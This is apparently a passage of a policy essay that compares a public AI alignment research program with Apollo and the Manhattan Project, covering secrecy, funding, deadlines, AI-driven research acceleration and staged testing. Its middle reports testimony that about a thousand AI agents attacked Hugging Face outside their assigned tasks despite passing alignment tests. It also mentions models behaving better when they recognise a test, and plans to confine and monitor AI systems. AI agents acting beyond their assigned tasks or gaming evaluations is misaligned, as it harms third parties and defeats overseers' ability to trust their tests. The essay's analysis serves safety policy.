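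Ownership may matter more for alignment than it did for the bomb or the Moon landing. A bomb design is worth more to a country when its rivals don't have it. But an uncontrolled Chinese AI system could harm Americans too, so the United States has good reason to want Chinese companies to use any reliable control method American researchers find. This is a reason to publish alignment methods, at least those that don't also make AI much more capable, but not to share AGI itself.

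Who would be in charge is already a practical question. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes a new presidential task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, that has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in AI. If the task force proposes a research program, a security official will have led the planning.

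### How far the contrast holds

Apollo was itself part of the Cold War competition, and its openness helped the United States compete, since the country could gain prestige only if the world saw it win. At the United Nations in September 1963, Kennedy proposed a joint American and Soviet expedition to the Moon, but it never happened.

The Soviet Union lost prestige when it lost the race to the Moon, but a country that expected to lose a race to AGI might fear for its independence. In the strategy paper behind their 2025 warning, Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks argue that a state's rivals would probably threaten or carry out sabotage, such as cyberattacks, to stop it from building superintelligence (summarized in Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #49*). Civilian management would do little to reassure those rivals if the project were still building superintelligence. An alignment program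 that trained no frontier models would worry them much less. Hammond's program would worry them more, because the largest training runs would take place in secret American facilities and other governments would have to take their purpose on trust.

A program's name may still affect how other countries see it. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, calls the Genesis Mission the Manhattan of the AI age in its headline, although the mission is about science. If American officials want foreign governments to believe that a program is peaceful, naming it after the bomb project would make that harder.

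Apollo and the Manhattan Project also differed in secrecy only by degree. NASA had to withhold discoveries of military value, and the Manhattan Project published a long technical report within days of Hiroshima. According to *Nuclear espionage and AI governance*, the report made clear what people could and could not discuss, which helped limit leaks from tens of thousands of former employees. Soviet spies still obtained the bomb design despite the project's secrecy.

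A safety program would need a similar line. Its researchers might discover how to plant hidden behavior in a model, or how to defeat the safeguards of every model on the market. Even publishing a test for deception can be risky, because developers train models on internet text, and a model trained on a description of the test may pass it without being more honest. Bengio's proposal for open academic research alongside a classified network deals with this better than a wholly open or wholly secret program would.

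Outsiders can't check secret work. An article in Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the dissent of atomic scientists, who kept working on the bomb because they believed they had to beat Germany. Germany had already decided against a crash program in 1942. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run a central AGI project, but lists protections such a project would need. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the power to block new training runs. The project would set thresholds in advance for halting work, and staff could raise safety concerns anonymously through a process that had to resolve them. The classified part of an alignment program would need much the same protections.

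Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of others in AI policy. She cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She finds the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But a launch does its damage directly, whereas an AI model does much of its harm later, when people misuse it. Nothing in nuclear policy resembles the public release of a technology that anyone can use and improve.

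Gibbons concludes that the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race to AGI would leave it less of both, whether it was called an Apollo program or a Manhattan Project. A deadline for safety results would not necessarily have that effect, though it would if officials responded to a missed deadline by declaring the problem solved. Her point about sole authority also applies to public programs, because giving the decision to a general or an agency head instead of a chief executive would still leave it with one person.

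*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Comparing AI to Apollo carries the opposite risk of too much reassurance, because Apollo's crew came home from the Moon on schedule. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, objects that people tend to choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings.

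### Other models

Laye would rather copy Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Companies would keep building AI, while the government set goals and tests, funded a few long shots, coordinated computing power and protected the companies from spies. He cites a forecasting workshop whose participants doubted that the government could run AI development directly, because the talent is in private companies. His plan is meant to advance capability, and its target is an AI researcher that achieves ten years of progress in one. A Warp Speed for alignment would pay companies for methods that worked, but alignment researchers have no test they trust as much as vaccine makers trusted clinical trials.

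Several countries would own a program modeled on CERN and share its costs and results. This would make it look less like one country's bid for dominance, but the members would first have to agree on its rules and budget. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, first proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind, and later argued for one devoted to safety. He argues that the work isn't profitable for companies and that some problems are too complex for a single laboratory. Marcus doesn't seem to insist on the name, since Hammond lists him among those who informally endorsed a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

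In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Lilian Coral calls nuclear weapons a counter-productive analogy and prefers the genome project as a model for turning a revolutionary technology to public benefit. The project's main lesson for alignment may be to share results quickly. In 1996 its leaders agreed to release new DNA sequences within a day, so that no laboratory or company could keep them to itself. Alignment researchers could follow that rule for tools that help people inspect or control a model, but not for the experiments in Hammond's red tier.

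## Objections to the comparison, and the replies

### A goal anyone can check

In July 1969 anyone with a television could see that NASA had met Kennedy's goal. An alignment program would have no such moment, because researchers don't agree on what success would look like. Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda raised this objection in 2023, writing in a line quoted by Byrd that "ten thousand researchers have ten thousand different ideas" about what AI safety means and how to achieve it. *Panic about overhyped AI risk could lead to the wrong kind of regulation* also points out that nuclear weapons are one class of technology with one use, while AI covers everything from social media algorithms to medical diagnosis, which makes it hard to set a single goal for all of it. Kaushik and Korda don't dismiss the dangers, and one of them got ChatGPT to explain how to build a fertilizer bomb and turn it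 into a dirty bomb.

Byrd notes that the Manhattan Project, which employed some 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers, had one clear goal, to build an atomic bomb quickly, whereas what would make AI safe is much less clear. Byrd grants that this objection has some truth but doesn't think it is fatal, because a small founding team would settle what needs doing before the program grew. Byrd seems right about the order in which to spend the money, but the reply depends on the small team finding an answer, and Byrd writes elsewhere in the same paper that nobody can yet define alignment. A harder test of the reply is whether anyone can write down a goal today and set a deadline for it.

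A program could set several testable goals. One, extending IFP's sleeper-agent pilot, is that by 2030 defenders can find nearly all the harmful behavior attackers have hidden in 50 models the defenders have never seen, without flagging clean models. Another is for researchers to predict, from a model's internal workings, how it will behave in situations that outside testers keep secret. A third is to confine a highly capable model in a secured data center for a year while skilled attackers, human and AI, try to get it out. The most ambitious is a mathematical proof that a system will always accept correction, which would be the easiest to check but may be impossible to obtain.

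A model could meet one of these goals and still be dangerous, because none of them is the same as alignment. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, gave a recent example. About a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, although they knew that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Kokotajlo said the models had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. A program whose stated goal was a good score on those tests would have met it before the attack.

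Byrd's reply therefore works best if the small team sets a series of goals with deadlines, each ruling out one way of failing, and replaces a goal once models can pass its test without being any safer. This approach is closer to the early Human Genome Project, which had to improve its own tools first, than to Apollo.

### Who owns the models

As Apollo's customer, NASA wrote the specifications, paid the bills and could reject hardware that failed inspection, and nobody else was buying lunar landers. A public alignment program would lack this power over the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The labs own the models, have many other customers and could ignore the program's findings. The Counterfactual argues that without legislation, "every technical safety advance is effectively optional."

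Even when adoption is optional, companies will adopt a free method that makes their products more reliable. They have much less reason to adopt one that makes a model slower, more expensive or less capable. The government could require such methods in the AI systems it buys, which would put it in a position similar to NASA's, but only for its own purchases. A law could cover every lab, but Congress would have to pass it. The Counterfactual reports that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than 300 times the $310,000 spent that year by the CAIS Action Fund, an AI safety advocacy group.

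Private ownership also limits what outsiders can learn. Kokotajlo told the senators that METR, an independent evaluator, could investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AI agents, and had six days on the premises to do it. Anthropic later gave METR much wider access for a study of how fast its research was moving, but kept the right to redact the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason is respectable, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a program as open as Apollo, because some of the best evidence about risk may be what a careful program shouldn't publish.

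AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 plan for slowing AI development, warns that if the companies align their systems, a tiny group of people could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences. If the labs had used the program's results to do this, taxpayers would have paid for the method that made private control dependable. Neither a research program by itself nor a requirement that labs use an alignment technique settles whose intentions the AI should follow.

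### Money that makes things worse

Alignment research has sped up AI before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the technique partly as safety work, and it later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which brought heavy investment into AI. A large public program could also speed up AI in less visible ways, for instance by training thousands of researchers whom AI labs then hire.

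Lee answered that a billion dollars of spillover hardly matters when companies already spend hundreds of billions on capability. But the human feedback technique's effect on the industry had little to do with what the original research cost. A better reply is that the program could choose its work carefully. Tools for catching a misbehaving model probably do less for capability than new training methods, though a good detector also helps a company find and fix faults in its products.

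Kokotajlo suggests funding safety research in a way that could also slow AI development. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half their computing power for AI research and development. Kokotajlo wants the government to redirect it. If the share fell to 10 percent, for example, the freed chips could go to safety research, useful products and lower prices. An alignment program supplied this way would take computing power away from the AI race instead of adding to it. But the government would have to compel the companies, and its inspectors would need to distinguish safety experiments from capability experiments, which is often difficult.

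Large sums can also push a field toward work that reviewers find familiar. This happened to nanotechnology, which Eric Drexler popularized in the 1980s as the building of molecular machines. When the U.S. government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, most of the money went to materials, chemistry and electronics at very small scales, and little went to the machines that had made the idea famous. Much of that science was valuable. An alignment program could similarly fund a great deal of respectable work on reliability while making no progress on how to control a system smarter than its makers.

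The usual reply, and Rosenblatt's, is to fund many approaches at once. Kennedy's plan to develop two kinds of booster side by side offers some support for this, but engineers could measure both boosters on a test stand. Without a trusted test for alignment, a program might keep ten approaches going for years with no good reason to drop any of them, or drop the right one because it looked odd. Running approaches in parallel protects against a bad choice only if different people choose them, because ten approaches picked by one panel with one set of tastes may share the same mistake.

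Prizes would let researchers choose their own methods, and The Counterfactual suggests using leftover philanthropic money to fund billion-dollar prizes. But a prize needs a checkable goal even more than a grant does, because someone has to decide who won.

### Eight years

Apollo took just over eight years, from Kennedy's speech to the landing. An alignment program that began in January 2027 and took as long would finish in early 2035. Kokotajlo estimates about a 50 percent chance that companies will have automated the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028.

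METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that the pace has changed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

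The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and Mowshowitz gives roughly 1.3 to 3. The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

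Even so, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. If the pace merely stayed at double the old rate, eight years would bring sixteen years' worth of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calls this extrapolation naive, though an Apollo schedule looks too slow even without it.

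One reply is that AI will speed up alignment research as well. It probably will, but METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear answers, and alignment research has few of those. If AI makes capability research twice as fast and alignment research only 1.5 times as fast, alignment will fall further behind every year.

The other reply is to slow AI development first. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They make all AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes those years as a cautious decade spent partly on solving alignment.

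AI systems would do most of the alignment work. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text but was speaking only for himself, describes the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In the early 2030s, both countries let companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling, which the countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and put billions of copies of the AIs to work on alignment. Since nobody can be sure that these AIs are trustworthy, they stay in sealed data centers, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. Their first task is to make themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest of the research. In the best case, they replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people can prove things about.

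Alexander allows about ten years for this, but the scenario leaves closer to five between a pause in the mid-2030s and superintelligence in 2040. Alexander says the date could slip, and that if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should give them that time.

The plan does have a deadline for its earlier stages. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of the world's existing AI chips, and that a country cheating with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to build something decisive. The deadline is based on how long the agreement could last if a country cheated, which seems a better way to set a deadline for safety work than picking a date to win a contest, as Kennedy did.

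A public program would have years to work under a treaty, but no such treaty exists. Without one, the fallback in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) is for safety-minded companies at the front to pause for as long as their lead lasts, perhaps two months or six, and spend the time on alignment with very advanced AI. A public program could still be useful in that case. Its main job would be to have tests, secure facilities and trained people ready before the pause began, so it would need to start well before anyone knew whether there would be a treaty.

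### Keeping the money coming

NASA's appropriations peaked in fiscal 1966 and then fell about as steeply as they had climbed, according to Gangale's *Apollo, Artemis, and beyond* (2026). They fell partly because most of the development work was finished, but Congress was also paying for the Vietnam War and did not want to buy more than the 15 Saturn V rockets NASA had ordered. Gangale blames the mood of the country more than any president. As the civil rights, antiwar and environmental movements grew, the space program came to seem a minor concern. NASA later canceled two Moon missions to help pay for the Space Shuttle.

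Apollo could survive this because it needed to succeed only once. An alignment program probably couldn't, since a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. Gangale also describes how the deadline set back longer-term work. In the speech that set the Moon goal, Kennedy asked for more money for a nuclear rocket that might one day carry people to Mars. In December 1962 he postponed its flight test, saying the Moon had to come first, and a year later Johnson canceled the test. A program with a 2030 goal for today's models would face the same pressure to put off research on later models.

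Biodefense is a more recent test of the Apollo name. In January 2021, with more than 400,000 Americans dead from COVID-19, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* called on the government to end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. It listed 15 technology priorities, including vaccine candidates prepared in advance and better protective equipment. The most ambitious version of the program would cost about $10 billion a year, while the Commission expected COVID-19 to cost the country $16 trillion. The Commission asked Congress for multi-year appropriations to break what it called the "cycle of panic and neglect." It also judged that ending pandemics was more achievable than landing on the Moon had been in 1961.

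That September the Biden administration produced a pandemic plan, and the Commission praised it. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *notes on apollo report on biodefense*, linked to news of a $65 billion request with the words "It might actually happen????" Congress never funded the $65 billion program, and biodefense continued to rely largely on the ordinary budgets of separate agencies. The Commission followed up with *The Athena Agenda*, which made further recommendations for carrying out the original ones.

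This is discouraging for alignment, because the biodefense program had a disaster that everyone had lived through, a bipartisan sponsor, a list of technologies and a price far below the cost of doing nothing. AI matters less to voters. In the Yale Youth Poll of spring 2026, which The Counterfactual cites, AI ranked near the bottom of 30 issues at 24 percent, compared with 84 percent for the cost of living. An alignment program would be much cheaper than Apollo, which helps, and Congress could appropriate several years of money at the start, but a later Congress could take back whatever hadn't been spent. An endowment outside the government, which The Counterfactual proposes for the field as a whole, would be harder to cut, but it wouldn't be much like Apollo.

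### Testing in stages

NASA's approach to testing may be the part of Apollo most worth copying. Each mission tried a few new things and kept a way for the crew to get home. In October 1968, Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit. Apollo 8 then flew one around the Moon, and Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit. In May 1969, Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about nine miles of the lunar surface and, as planned, climbed back up without landing. Apollo 11 landed two months later.

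An AI developer could do something similar without first settling what alignment is. A new model would work in a sealed environment, then inside the company with every action logged, then with a small group of outside users. Before each step, the developer would write down which results would stop the rollout. Plan A's shared ceiling applies the same idea to capability. The analogy has limits, since a model may behave better when it recognizes a test, which a rocket can't do, and a company can't bring back a model once someone has stolen a copy.

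NASA was also less careful than the sequence suggests. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal that NASA had not classed as hazardous. In April 1968, on the second flight of the Saturn V, two engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. NASA tested its repairs on the ground and put three astronauts on the next flight. That flight succeeded, but even then the deadline was creating pressure to test less.

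By January 1986 NASA was largely putting the schedule ahead of safety. The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times. Since 1981 engineers had been finding that hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints, which the design did not allow for, and every safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance. The night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the launch should have required proof of safety. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, found that working engineers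 put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

AI companies could make the same mistake. A lab that keeps releasing models with known faults and sees no catastrophe can become reassured, as NASA was about its eroded seals. Kokotajlo fears that the industry will think it has solved a problem when it has only "applied some duct tape that will fall off later." The obvious safeguard is an office that is independent of the launch schedule and can stop a launch, but NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger and still lost Columbia in 2003 to falling foam, another fault it had learned to live with.
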